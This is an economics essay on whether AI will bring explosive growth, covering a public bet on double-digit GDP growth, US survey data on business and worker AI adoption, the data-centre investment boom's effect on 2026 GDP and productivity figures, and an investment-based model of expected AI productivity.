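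At odds of four to one, someone who cares only about the average payout should bet on fast growth if they think its chance is above 20 percent, and against it if they think the chance is lower. But money may be worth less in a world of explosive growth, because people would already be much richer. If a dollar were worth half as much to MacAskill in that world, he would need a chance of at least 33 percent to break even. The same reasoning makes the bet more attractive to Moll, who would have to pay only if growth made money worth less to him. The odds therefore do not show that either man puts the chance at 20 percent. The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he would side with Moll.

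The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made an earlier bet on explosive growth with Ted Sanders, also at four to one. Barnett wins if, in any year before 2043, world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30 percent, according to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. The energy condition protects him if GDP statistics miss the change, a protection Moll's opponents lack. The stakes are shares in a stock-market fund, which would probably rise in value in a boom, and this partly solves the problem of money being worth less.

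### What the bet would settle

If output per person grew by 15 percent in a year, the claim that double-digit growth is extremely unlikely would fail. A win for Moll would be much harder to interpret, as a few possible growth paths from 2027 to 2033 show.

| Growth of real GDP per person | Level in 2033 compared with 2026 | Winning side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent every year | 1.15 times | Against fast growth |
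| 4.5 percent every year | 1.36 times | Against fast growth |
| 8 percent every year | 1.71 times | Against fast growth |
| 14 percent every year | 2.50 times | Against fast growth |
| 2 percent for six years, then 16 percent | 1.31 times | For fast growth |

Moll would win the $10,000 bet even if growth reached 8 percent a year, which would be almost unprecedented in a rich country and would clearly count as a slower transformative path. He would also win at 14 percent, although the essay he wrote with Imas would then have been badly wrong. The threshold only separates explosive or nearly explosive growth from everything else, so a win for Moll would not show that the economy had remained ordinary.

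In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP growth is 15.4 percent at the start of 2030. If the population grew by half a percent a year, growth per person would be about 14.8 percent, just short of the bet's threshold. A slight further acceleration during 2030 would settle the bet.

The survey cannot be used to set odds for the bet, because a five-year average can obscure a single year of explosive growth. Four years of 2 percent growth and one of 15 percent average only 4.5 percent, which is well within the economists' range for the rapid scenario. Probably few of the economists had such a path in mind, since their explanations mostly described slow adoption.

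The deadline also excludes the last three years of a ten-year window starting at the end of 2026. If AI reached the rapid level in 2030 and firms needed four years to build the robots and data centres, growth could explode in 2034, just after Moll had won the bet.

The bet also does not depend on how capable AI becomes. If AI progress stalled in 2028, Moll would win without any test of his claim that even an explosion in capability will not bring double-digit growth. The bet would test that claim directly if the parties agreed to cancel it unless AI reached something like the rapid scenario by 2030. A second threshold of 5 percent growth for three years in a row would show whether the slower path had begun.

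## Business adoption of AI, 2022 to 2026

The economists in the 2026 forecasting survey mostly expected slow adoption to hold back growth. Contrary to that expectation, AI has spread faster than personal computers did since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by November 2026 a quarter of US firms were using it. But how little workers use it supports the economists' view. In mid-2026, workers used generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, in only about 6 percent of their working hours.

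### The Census Bureau's survey

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023 it began asking whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent at first to about 10 percent by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

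In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to cover AI in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17.3 percent. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) found that measured use rose by 159 percent in manufacturing after the change, but by only 47 percent in professional services. A factory that used AI to write advertisements but not on its production line could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

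By early October 2026 the share had reached 24.6 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which collects the Bureau's figures. The Bureau then changed the wording again because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first two readings after that change were 24.2 and 25.0 percent. The second, which is the newest, covers the two weeks to 1 November and suggests that the new name has not confused many people.

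Business use of AI rose nearly fourfold in three years, counting only the growth that occurred while the wording stayed the same. The unadjusted rise, from 3.7 percent to 25 percent, is nearly sevenfold. Growth in the share has sped up recently, from about 2 percentage points between mid-November 2025 and early May 2026 to about 5 points in the next five months.

Large firms use AI most. An average of 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it across the six surveys ending in early October 2026, up from around 30 percent in February. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the figure was between 21 and 24 percent, and it was slightly higher for those with one to four employees than for those with five to nineteen.

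AI use varies even more by sector. In spring 2026, it was 39.7 percent in the information sector, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and around 14 percent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Health care and social assistance was close to the national average, at 25.3 percent in the latest reading. Within that sector, Kent Applied found that nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

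Firms used to overestimate how quickly they would adopt AI, but more recently they have underestimated it. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent within six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to TechInformed's account of a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. In the surveys up to May 2026, no more than 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI six months later, but the share using it had already passed that level by September.

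### Why 18 and 69 percent can both be right

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, found that 18 percent of US firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia over the same months and found that 69 percent of their firms used AI.

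Part of the gap comes from how the surveys count firms. About 95 percent of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27 percent of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers. The Census figure of 18 percent counts every firm equally. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the figure to 32 percent.

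Differences in firm size probably explain less of the gap than Allen suggests. In the US part of the executive survey, firms using AI employed 78 percent of workers, so the fair comparison is with the employment-weighted figure of 32 percent. Weighting by employment raises that figure from 18 percent, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between 18 and 78.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from what respondents count as use and from who answers. The Census question first asked about using AI to produce goods and services, so people who fill in the form regularly may still count only substantial use. About a tenth of them say they don't know. A chief executive might say yes because some employees use a chatbot, and may feel some pressure to do so. Only about 10 percent of the businesses contacted answered the detailed Census questions, so those that did may be unrepresentative.

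The Census survey probably misses some AI use. It found that firms whose workers used AI for their tasks employed 41 percent of the workforce. But in a separate survey in November 2025, 41 percent of workers said they personally used generative AI for their jobs. Few firms have every employee using it, so the firms with at least some use must employ considerably more than 41 percent of workers.

Other measures give different results. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data come from Ramp, a business payments company whose customers are not a random sample of firms. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) gives Ramp's exact figure and compares it with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which over a third of respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in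 revenue.

| What the measure counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18 percent |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32 percent |
| US workers using generative AI for their jobs | November 2025 | 41 percent |
| Executives' firms in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69 percent |
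| Executives' firms in the United States, weighted by employment | November 2025 | 78 percent |
| US businesses paying for AI, in Ramp's data | September 2026 | 55.9 percent |
| Organisations in McKinsey's worldwide survey | May and June 2026 | nearly 90 percent |

All of these measure how widely businesses use AI. Ramp's index, for example, counts any payment, so a business with one subscription counts as much as one that spends millions.

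### What firms say AI has done

More than 90 percent of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment at their firms over the past three years, and 89 percent reported no effect on sales per employee. Over two thirds used AI themselves in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours. Over the next three years, however, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to reduce employment by 0.7 percent. US executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25 percent.

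A gain of 2.25 percent over three years is about 0.75 percentage points a year, closer to Anthropic's modest scenario than to its substantial one. Because executives know their own firms, their forecasts are useful evidence of what they plan to do, but they are weaker evidence of what AI will make possible. The executives answered before the large capability gains of 2026, and someone who uses a chatbot for 1.5 hours a week may have little idea what a team of agents can do. A separate group of US employees answered the same questions and were more hopeful about jobs, expecting AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

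The Census Bureau's results on jobs are similar. In its survey of late 2025 and early 2026, 2.3 percent of firms said AI had increased their employment, 2.0 percent said AI had reduced it, and 95.7 percent reported no change. Those figures had barely changed in two years, as Tabarrok points out, although far more firms were using AI by then.

### Faster than the personal computer

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming used a survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 to compare the spread of generative AI with that of earlier technologies. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, nearly 40 percent had used generative AI. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that the internet had reached 20 percent after two years and the personal computer 20 percent after three. Their paper *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in 2026, measures each technology's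 spread from the date its first mass-market product went on sale. By that measure, generative AI has also spread faster at work than the personal computer did, though its lead there is smaller than in overall use.

The latest figures come from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). In May 2026, 62 percent of adults used generative AI and 45 percent of workers used it for their jobs, up from 28 percent of workers in August 2024. This adoption is extremely fast by the standards of the lags measured for earlier technologies.

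But the comparison makes AI adoption look somewhat stronger than it is. A personal computer in the early 1980s often cost well over a thousand dollars, so an office that bought one had a strong reason to find a use for it. Anyone with a computer or phone can try a chatbot for free. *Mind the Gap*, by Bick, Blandin and colleagues, finds that the United States is also ahead of Europe in AI use, and links the difference partly to whether firms encourage their workers to use AI.

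### How much work people do with AI

Use per worker has grown much more slowly. The figures below come from the same survey of US workers, reported in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and the data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

| Share of US workers or working hours | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2 percent | 39.2 percent |
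| Working hours in which people used it | 4.1 percent | 6.3 percent |
| Working hours it saved | 1.4 percent | 2.2 percent |

About three quarters of the growth in hours of use came from new users. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more, but Bick and colleagues found that average hours per user had been flat since late 2024. Use per user has therefore grown only slightly, if at all.

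The figures also imply, as a rough estimate, that work taking 6.3 hours with AI would take about 8.5 hours without it. That is a saving of 26 percent, almost the same as the 27 percent Acemoglu assumed in 2024. The number of hours worked with AI is higher than Korinek and colleagues assumed, since their scenarios start with AI doing 1.4 percent of all work. The two measures are not quite comparable, because a person who uses AI during an hour of work may still do most of that work.

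Bick and colleagues describe current use as "widespread but shallow". They showed each worker up to ten important tasks from their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI helped with. In over 80 percent of occupations, more than a fifth of workers used generative AI for their jobs. But only 2.8 percent of tasks had a majority of workers using it. The highest share was 61 percent, for reading documents for technical information. No one reported using it to drive a truck or collect a specimen from a patient, and only about 10 percent of licensed practical nurses used it at all.

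Differences between tasks explain only about 11 percent of the variation in AI use, and adding differences between people raises that to 44 percent. Some people use AI for nearly everything while others with the same job rarely use it, so workers could use AI much more even if the models didn't improve.

Workers may use AI for more tasks as they gain experience with it. Among people in similar jobs, those who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, out of an average of 4.7 tasks per worker. Some of that difference may be because enthusiasts start earlier. Even if experience caused all of it, gains of that size would take years to turn shallow use into deep use.

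Firms' use of AI is limited too. Of the firms that used AI in late 2025, 57 percent used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau asked about, most often sales and marketing. Bonney and colleagues also found that two thirds used AI only to help people with tasks, not to replace any tasks or create new ones. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number.

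### Work that people hand over entirely

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, is better suited to detecting work that AI does by itself than surveys of workers, which are poor at this. The September 2025 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), found that the share of conversations in which people handed Claude a complete task had risen from 27 to 39 percent in about eight months. Among businesses that connected Claude directly to their own software, 77 percent of uses were automated. The report also found that a lack of relevant information held back more complex uses. For example, a model can't settle an insurance claim if it can't access the policy documents.

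In the newest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself in each session on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, an agent designed mainly for programming, scored 0.37 points higher on average than ordinary chats and sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of work. For example, a typical blog post took 13 exchanges with Claude in chat or Cowork, but only one human instruction in Claude Code. The gap remained when the same model did the work in both, so product design can lead people to delegate more even without a better model.

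For better-paid kinds of work, Claude produced more text per reply, but people also sent more messages. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that AI is assisting people in the most valuable work rather than replacing them, at least in chat and Cowork.

These studies can't show how much of the economy's work AI does, because they cover only Claude users. More than a third of weekday conversations in chat and Cowork are personal. In the user survey published with the June edition, about 30 percent of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US workers. Bick and colleagues add that software that sorts chats into work tasks usually has no record of the user's occupation, so it files a lawyer's draft and a scientist's report under general headings such as editing. In chat data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, the ten most common tasks make up 46 to 61 percent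 of use, compared with 22 percent in the survey of workers.

Anthropic is an example of much deeper use. By August 2026, its agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Programmers produced more code and sales staff closed more deals, but people's attention became the bottleneck. Non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Waiting for a person caused 80 percent of the delays in agents' sessions, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The typical employee also spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier. A firm could therefore have more agent hours than human hours and still be far from doubling its output.

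Most firms would also have to reorganise first. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies reported few layoffs but less hiring, and the most valuable uses often involved changing people's roles and how the workplace operated. Factory owners also learned that they had to reorganise work to get the most from electric motors. Because the companies interviewed are all Anthropic's customers, they are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most.

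### If half of workers save 5 percent of their hours

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week, and AI lets half of them do their usual work in 5 percent less time. Each of those 50 people saves two hours, so the firm saves 100 hours out of 4,000. If they all go home early, the firm produces the same output in 3,900 hours, and

*output per hour rises by 4,000 ÷ 3,900 − 1 = 2.56 percent*

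If the people who save time stay and do more of the same work, each produces 1 ÷ 0.95 = 1.053 times as much as before. Averaged across the firm, the gain is half as large, which means a one-off rise of at most about 2.6 percent in output per hour if everyone's work is equally valuable. The maximum is 3.2 percent if the people who save time produce 50 percent more per hour than the others.

The actual gain would probably be much smaller. Some employees would take longer breaks while still recording 40 hours. Others would write unnecessarily long reports, which their colleagues would spend time reading. Nurses could finish their charts early and still have to wait for a doctor to discharge the patient, so the hospital would treat no more people. Workers may also overestimate the time they save, as the programmers in METR's trial did. Suppose the true saving is 75 hours instead of 100, and a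 third of that produces nothing extra. Output per hour then rises by about 1.3 percent, half the maximum. Spread over two or three years, that would be very hard to see in national statistics.

Alex Imas argues in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that experiments show larger gains than the economy does partly because experimenters usually choose narrow, well-defined tasks and often train the participants. By contrast, only 36 percent of workers in one survey felt properly trained to use AI.

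The same arithmetic puts an upper limit on what generative AI has recently added to US growth. The share of working hours saved by generative AI rose from 1.8 to 2.2 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, though it barely changed in the last three months of that period. If workers turned every saved hour into output of average value, the increase would have raised output per hour by about 0.4 percent, out of total growth of more than 2 percent.

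However, the survey could miss very large savings. Its highest answer is "more than 4" extra hours a week, so a programmer whose agents save 30 hours gives the same answer as one who saves five. It also leaves out software that nobody at work notices is using AI.

### What each path would look like

On a fast path, shops, hospitals, builders and other ordinary businesses would have to hand whole processes over to AI within a year or two, not just add a chatbot to existing ones. On a slower path, most firms would use AI within a few years, but people would still do the great majority of the work without it. The table gives rough thresholds for mid-2028. The fast column assumes that hours of use double every year, and the slower column assumes that recent trends continue.

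| Measure in the United States | Latest reading in 2026 | Fast deepening, by mid-2028 | Wide but shallow use, by mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 25 percent | 45 percent or more | 33 to 45 percent |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3 percent | 25 percent or more | 9 to 11 percent |
| Working hours saved | 2.2 percent | 9 percent or more | 3 to 4 percent |
| Firms replacing tasks with AI | Mostly a few tasks | Many tasks in several functions | Mostly a few tasks |
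| Sectors with deep use | Parts of software and finance | Also retail, health care and construction | Mainly office-based sectors |

The first row is the least useful, because the number of firms could rise quickly on either path. The hours are more informative, but even at the fast figures, output per hour would rise by only about 3 percent a year. Explosive growth would require AI to finish large amounts of work without a person, and a survey of people's hours would cover less and less of that work as it grew. Statisticians would then need to ask firms what share of their finished work was done without any employee.

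Wide but shallow use of AI in 2028 would not rule out a fast economic transformation later, because new companies could build automated factories without any existing firm changing how it works. It also would not show whether AI was going to transform the economy slowly. Since late 2024, the share of hours in which people use AI has grown by about 1.3 percentage points a year, or about 30 percent a year. The share would be about 20 percent in 2036 if it kept adding 1.3 points a year, but close to 90 percent if it kept growing by 30 percent a year.

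## The AI investment boom in US output and financial markets

Americans still do most of their work without AI, but the companies that build data centres for it now spend enough to affect national statistics. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $381 billion in 2025 and planned about $755 billion for 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, and output per hour grew even faster. This growth is consistent with either the start of a productivity boom or an ordinary strong quarter in which companies bought a lot of imported computers, but the components of GDP fit the second better.

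### Growth figures and their revisions

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first put third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised it to 4.3 percent, mainly because of higher investment and consumer spending. These are annual rates, which show how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so output rose by only about 1 percent between the second quarter and the third. On 8 December the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published the matching productivity figures in *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026), with a larger revision.

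| US growth, annual rate unless stated | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, second quarter | 1.5 percent | 2.2 percent |
| GDP, third quarter | 3.4 percent | 4.3 percent |
| Consumer spending and private fixed investment, third quarter | 4.9 percent | 5.8 percent |
| Output per hour in nonfarm business, third quarter | 3.6 percent | 4.9 percent |
| The same, compared with a year earlier | 2.1 percent | 2.4 percent |
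| Output per hour in manufacturing, third quarter | 0.3 percent | −0.5 percent |

The 1.5 percent in the first row comes from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). BEA raised it to 2.2 percent a month later. The third-quarter figure could change again, because BEA normally publishes a third estimate in late December.

Raising annualised growth by 0.9 percentage points raises the level of output by about 0.2 percent. That is far too little to hide explosive growth, but it is about 40 percent of the gap between Anthropic's modest and extreme scenarios at the start of 2027.

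Quarterly growth also varies a great deal for reasons unrelated to AI. It was 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the fourth (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). In the year to the third quarter of 2026, GDP grew only about 2.2 percent. In late November, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn 2026) reported a running estimate of 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter. If AI caused growth to jump in January 2027, BEA would not publish its first estimate for that quarter until the end of April.

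### What a data centre adds to GDP

A 200-megawatt data centre campus costs about $8.2 billion, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). About two thirds of that pays for computing equipment, and the rest for land, buildings and power. If all the equipment came from abroad, the campus would add $8.2 billion to US investment and about $5.5 billion to imports, which statisticians subtract when calculating GDP, so GDP would rise by about $2.7 billion. Some of the equipment is American, so the actual increase is larger. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve estimated that about half of data centre spending goes on imports.

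Construction raises GDP growth only while spending on it is rising. If the developer builds an identical campus the next year, that campus contributes the same amount to GDP as the first did, so it adds nothing to growth.

The first estimate of third-quarter GDP shows how this worked nationally. *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the contributions of inventories and trade. The other contributions here are estimated from each component's growth and approximate share of GDP.

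| Component of GDP, first estimate for the third quarter | Contribution to growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Consumer spending | about 2.6 |
| Business and housing investment, without inventories | about 1.6 |
| Inventories | 1.6 |
| Exports minus imports | −3.3 |
| Government spending and rounding | about 0.9 |
| GDP | 3.4 |

Spending on information processing equipment, which includes the computers in data centres, grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent. If that equipment makes up 2 to 3 percent of GDP, it added between 0.7 and 1.1 percentage points to growth, around half or more of the contribution from business and housing investment. But BEA estimated this spending mainly from import data, so many of the same computers are also subtracted as imports in calculating GDP. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) notes that real imports grew at a rate of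 19.7 percent, largely because of computer chips and related products.

In the revised figures, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). This comparison leaves out building data centres and power stations, which mostly employs people in the United States. In the first estimate, inventories (goods that companies have produced or bought but not yet sold) made the largest difference from the previous quarter. Companies cannot keep adding to inventories faster every quarter, so that contribution is unlikely to last.

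In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate the effect of the whole boom. He estimated that data centre construction had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Adding the rise in share prices, which encourages wealthier households to spend, brought the effect to 0.6 percent. These are gains in the level of GDP, not in its annual growth, and they exclude any benefit from using AI. They are small partly because the economy was already close to full employment, so extra demand leads the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates higher, which reduces spending on things like housing. Furman stresses that other models could give different answers.

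Housing investment fell at a 3.3 percent rate in the third quarter. Baker says the AI investment boom takes resources directly from other industries, and that businesses in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers. Investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025.

### How long the boom could add to growth

The investment planned for coming years is much larger. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that US data centre projects will require about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. That would be a larger share of the economy than the canal, railway, electricity, highway or telecommunications booms took. Anthropic's extreme scenario would require far more, at half of GDP a year.

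Carollo and colleagues found that companies announced plans for over $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. In their middle scenario, based on projects announced by May 2026, data centre investment reaches an annual rate of more than $880 billion by the end of 2027. Shortages could delay this investment, since some gas turbines now take more than five years to arrive instead of two. Some local governments have also restricted data centres because of the power and water they use.

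Even if companies invest as much as forecast, the contribution to growth could fade quickly. *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a summary of the Federal Reserve paper by the Chinese financial news site 金融界, also gives Morgan Stanley's forecasts of investment by large cloud companies and their newer competitors: $946 billion in 2026, $1.66 trillion in 2027 and $1.77 trillion in 2028. If all of that were spent in the United States and half of it went on imports, the increase would add about 1.1 percentage points to US growth in 2027 but less than 0.2 points in 2028. Goldman Sachs economists wrote in October 2026, "We are passing the peak impulse from the AI boom."

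### Why output per hour rose

The demand for data centres may have raised measured productivity without any improvement in how people work. Hours worked in nonfarm business did not change in the third quarter, while output grew at a 4.9 percent rate. Businesses often handle a sudden rise in demand with the staff they have. Baker reports that inflation-adjusted restaurant spending grew at an 8.8 percent rate in the same quarter. A waiter who serves twelve tables instead of ten produces more per hour, even without new technology.

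Quarterly productivity growth is also hard to predict. On 30 October, Baker expected it to be slightly above 2 percent, but BLS reported 3.6 percent six days later and 4.9 percent in December.

Output per hour has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. The increase only brings growth back to about its average since 1947, which is 2.2 percent.

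Carollo and colleagues attribute the rise in productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI, because the rise began before many firms were using these tools and most firms still use them little or not at all. Even if workers used all of the 2.2 percent of hours that generative AI saves them to produce more, output per hour would be only about 2.3 percent higher than without AI. Spread over the period since 2019, that is 0.3 percentage points a year, less than half of the 0.8-point rise in productivity growth.

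The same calculation allows a larger gain from AI in recent years. If the gain is spread over the period since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the maximum is about 0.6 points a year.

The rise in worker productivity has plausible causes other than AI. Matthew Martin of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics told Marketplace (*Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up*, 2026) that businesses have invested heavily in equipment and research. Many people also found better jobs after the pandemic and have stayed long enough to get good at them. Some of the equipment may well be for AI, but a company can raise output per worker by buying more machines of any kind.

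### Signs of a productivity effect

The best evidence for an AI effect on productivity comes from the industries that use AI most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) found that since generative AI arrived, productivity in the information sector, which includes software and internet companies, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. By contrast, manufacturing output per hour was 0.1 percent lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

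One would expect that pattern if AI were raising productivity, but the information sector also includes companies that sell AI. These companies can earn large revenues with few employees, regardless of how much their customers gain from the product. The sector produces a little over 5 percent of US GDP, so an extra 5 percentage points of productivity growth there would add only about a quarter of a point to national productivity growth.

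BLS estimates that output per hour rose 2.4 percent over the year for all nonfarm businesses and 5.0 percent for nonfinancial corporations, which produce well over half of nonfarm business output. Both numbers can be right only if productivity fell in the remaining businesses. The corporate figure is preliminary, and BLS derives it from companies' costs and incomes, including profits, which rose very quickly. If revisions leave it largely unchanged, it deserves attention, because the same rate across the whole economy would put growth well above the modern record.

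Economists have also looked for a link between AI use and productivity. In March 2026 Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link across the whole economy, but a gain of about 30 percent in two uses, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*. The main calculation in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* showed that AI raised productivity, but the result was weaker under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. US national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so such estimates must rely on indirect measures of its use. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs debatable and says one has to squint to see them.

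### Prices and jobs

AI's effect on prices is easier to find. Carollo and colleagues looked at a group of consumer goods that includes computers, televisions, cameras and software. Prices in this group rose nearly 8 percent in the year to March 2026, after falling about 3 percent a year over the previous three years. Data centre developers had bid up the price of memory chips and storage, and some software companies may have charged customers for new AI features. The effect raised overall inflation modestly.

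Chip prices are rising because demand has exceeded the capacity to produce chips. Such shortages are common early in an investment boom and are weak evidence of how useful the chips will be. A productivity boom should eventually have the opposite effect, because AI that made goods and services cheaper to produce would push prices down.

Carollo and colleagues found small and mixed effects on jobs in the evidence they reviewed. One study they cite found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other workers after large language models appeared. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissing many, perhaps because beginners do more of the simple, standard tasks AI can handle. The affected occupations make up too little of total employment for the decline to change the national figures much.

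Carollo and colleagues did most of this work in June 2026, so they could not have detected an effect that began that summer. The third-quarter figures alone are too erratic to show one. This does not affect their conclusions about earlier years.

### Working backwards from investment

Some economists study investors' expectations because they can learn so little from current output. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter of the hedge fund Point72 assume that technology companies invest only as much as they can expect to earn back. They then ask how productive AI would have to be to justify the spending.

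Their model has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. Each produces

*output = z^(1 − α) × K^α*

where *z* is the sector's productivity and *K* its capital. A company keeps buying capital until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return its investors require. Leaving aside any expected future gains in productivity, this happens when

*α × (z ÷ K)^(1 − α) = required return + depreciation rate*

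If productivity jumps and the right-hand side stays the same, the company has to add capital until the ratio of *z* to *K* returns to its old level, so doubling productivity means doubling capital. We can therefore infer how productive companies expect capital to be from how much of it they want, and the required return cancels out of the calculation.

Annual investment by the five companies rises sevenfold, from $155 billion in 2022 to an estimated $1.09 trillion in 2027. Wachter and Wachter infer that productivity rises much less, by a factor of about 2.7. A hypothetical sector shows why investment can rise more than productivity. Suppose the sector has $800 billion of capital, of which 20 percent wears out each year, so it normally invests $160 billion a year. If its productivity rises by a factor of 2.7, it needs $2,160 billion of capital. Reaching that in two years takes investment of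 $840 billion in the first year and $976 billion in the second. After that, replacing worn-out equipment takes only $432 billion a year.

In this example, investment falls by more than half even though AI is exactly as productive as the companies hoped. A drop in data centre spending around 2029 would reduce GDP growth and probably share prices, but it would therefore not prove that AI was less productive than the companies had hoped.

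### From 5 to 58 percentage points by 2030

Wachter and Wachter calculate that GDP will grow by an extra 5 percentage points by 2030 if AI-sector productivity rises once by a factor of 2.7 and stays there. They also allow for a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. If both jumps occur, the extra growth is 58 percentage points in the paper's abstract but about 40 in its introduction. AI's share of the economy ranges from 8 to 39 percent.

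If AI starts at about 3 percent of GDP and output in the rest of the economy does not change, simple arithmetic gives a result close to the abstract's range.

| Further jumps after the first | AI productivity, as a multiple of the start | Extra GDP | AI's share of the economy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 5 percent | 8 percent | 25 percent |
| One | 7.3 | 19 percent | 18 percent | 50 percent |
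| Two | 19.7 | 56 percent | 38 percent | 25 percent |

A gain of 58 percent over four years would add about 12 percentage points a year to growth. Together with normal growth, that would be close to Anthropic's extreme scenario. The 5 percent gain would add about 1.2 points a year and falls between Anthropic's modest and substantial scenarios.

These ends of the range rest on very different evidence. Planned investment supports only the first jump. Wachter and Wachter took industry forecasts and the history of earlier technologies as signs that further jumps were possible, and they gave each further jump a 50 percent chance because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty. Investment data are therefore little help in predicting whether growth will reach double digits. A reader who gave a second jump a 10 percent chance could use the same model to defend a far lower forecast.

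The 5 percent estimate is also uncertain because it assumes that companies are right about their own returns. Telecommunications companies invested about 1.5 percent of US GDP at the peak of their boom in the late 1990s, and many lost heavily when demand fell short. Applying the same method to their plans in 1999 would have overestimated the revenue from the new networks.

Competition could cause the method to overstate productivity gains even if every company is rational. Suppose Microsoft builds a data centre mainly to stop customers from moving to Google. If the investment is worth $10 billion to Microsoft but causes Google to lose $8 billion, the economy gains only $2 billion. The model would count all $10 billion as evidence of higher productivity.

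Some of the spending also pays for higher prices. Wachter and Wachter treat spending in dollars as if it were adjusted for inflation, because they expect overall prices to rise by only 8 to 12 percent between 2024 and 2027. But computers are a large part of what these companies buy, and according to Baker, the price of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Wachter and Wachter also estimated the $1.09 trillion for 2027 themselves, because none of the five companies had published a formal forecast for that year.

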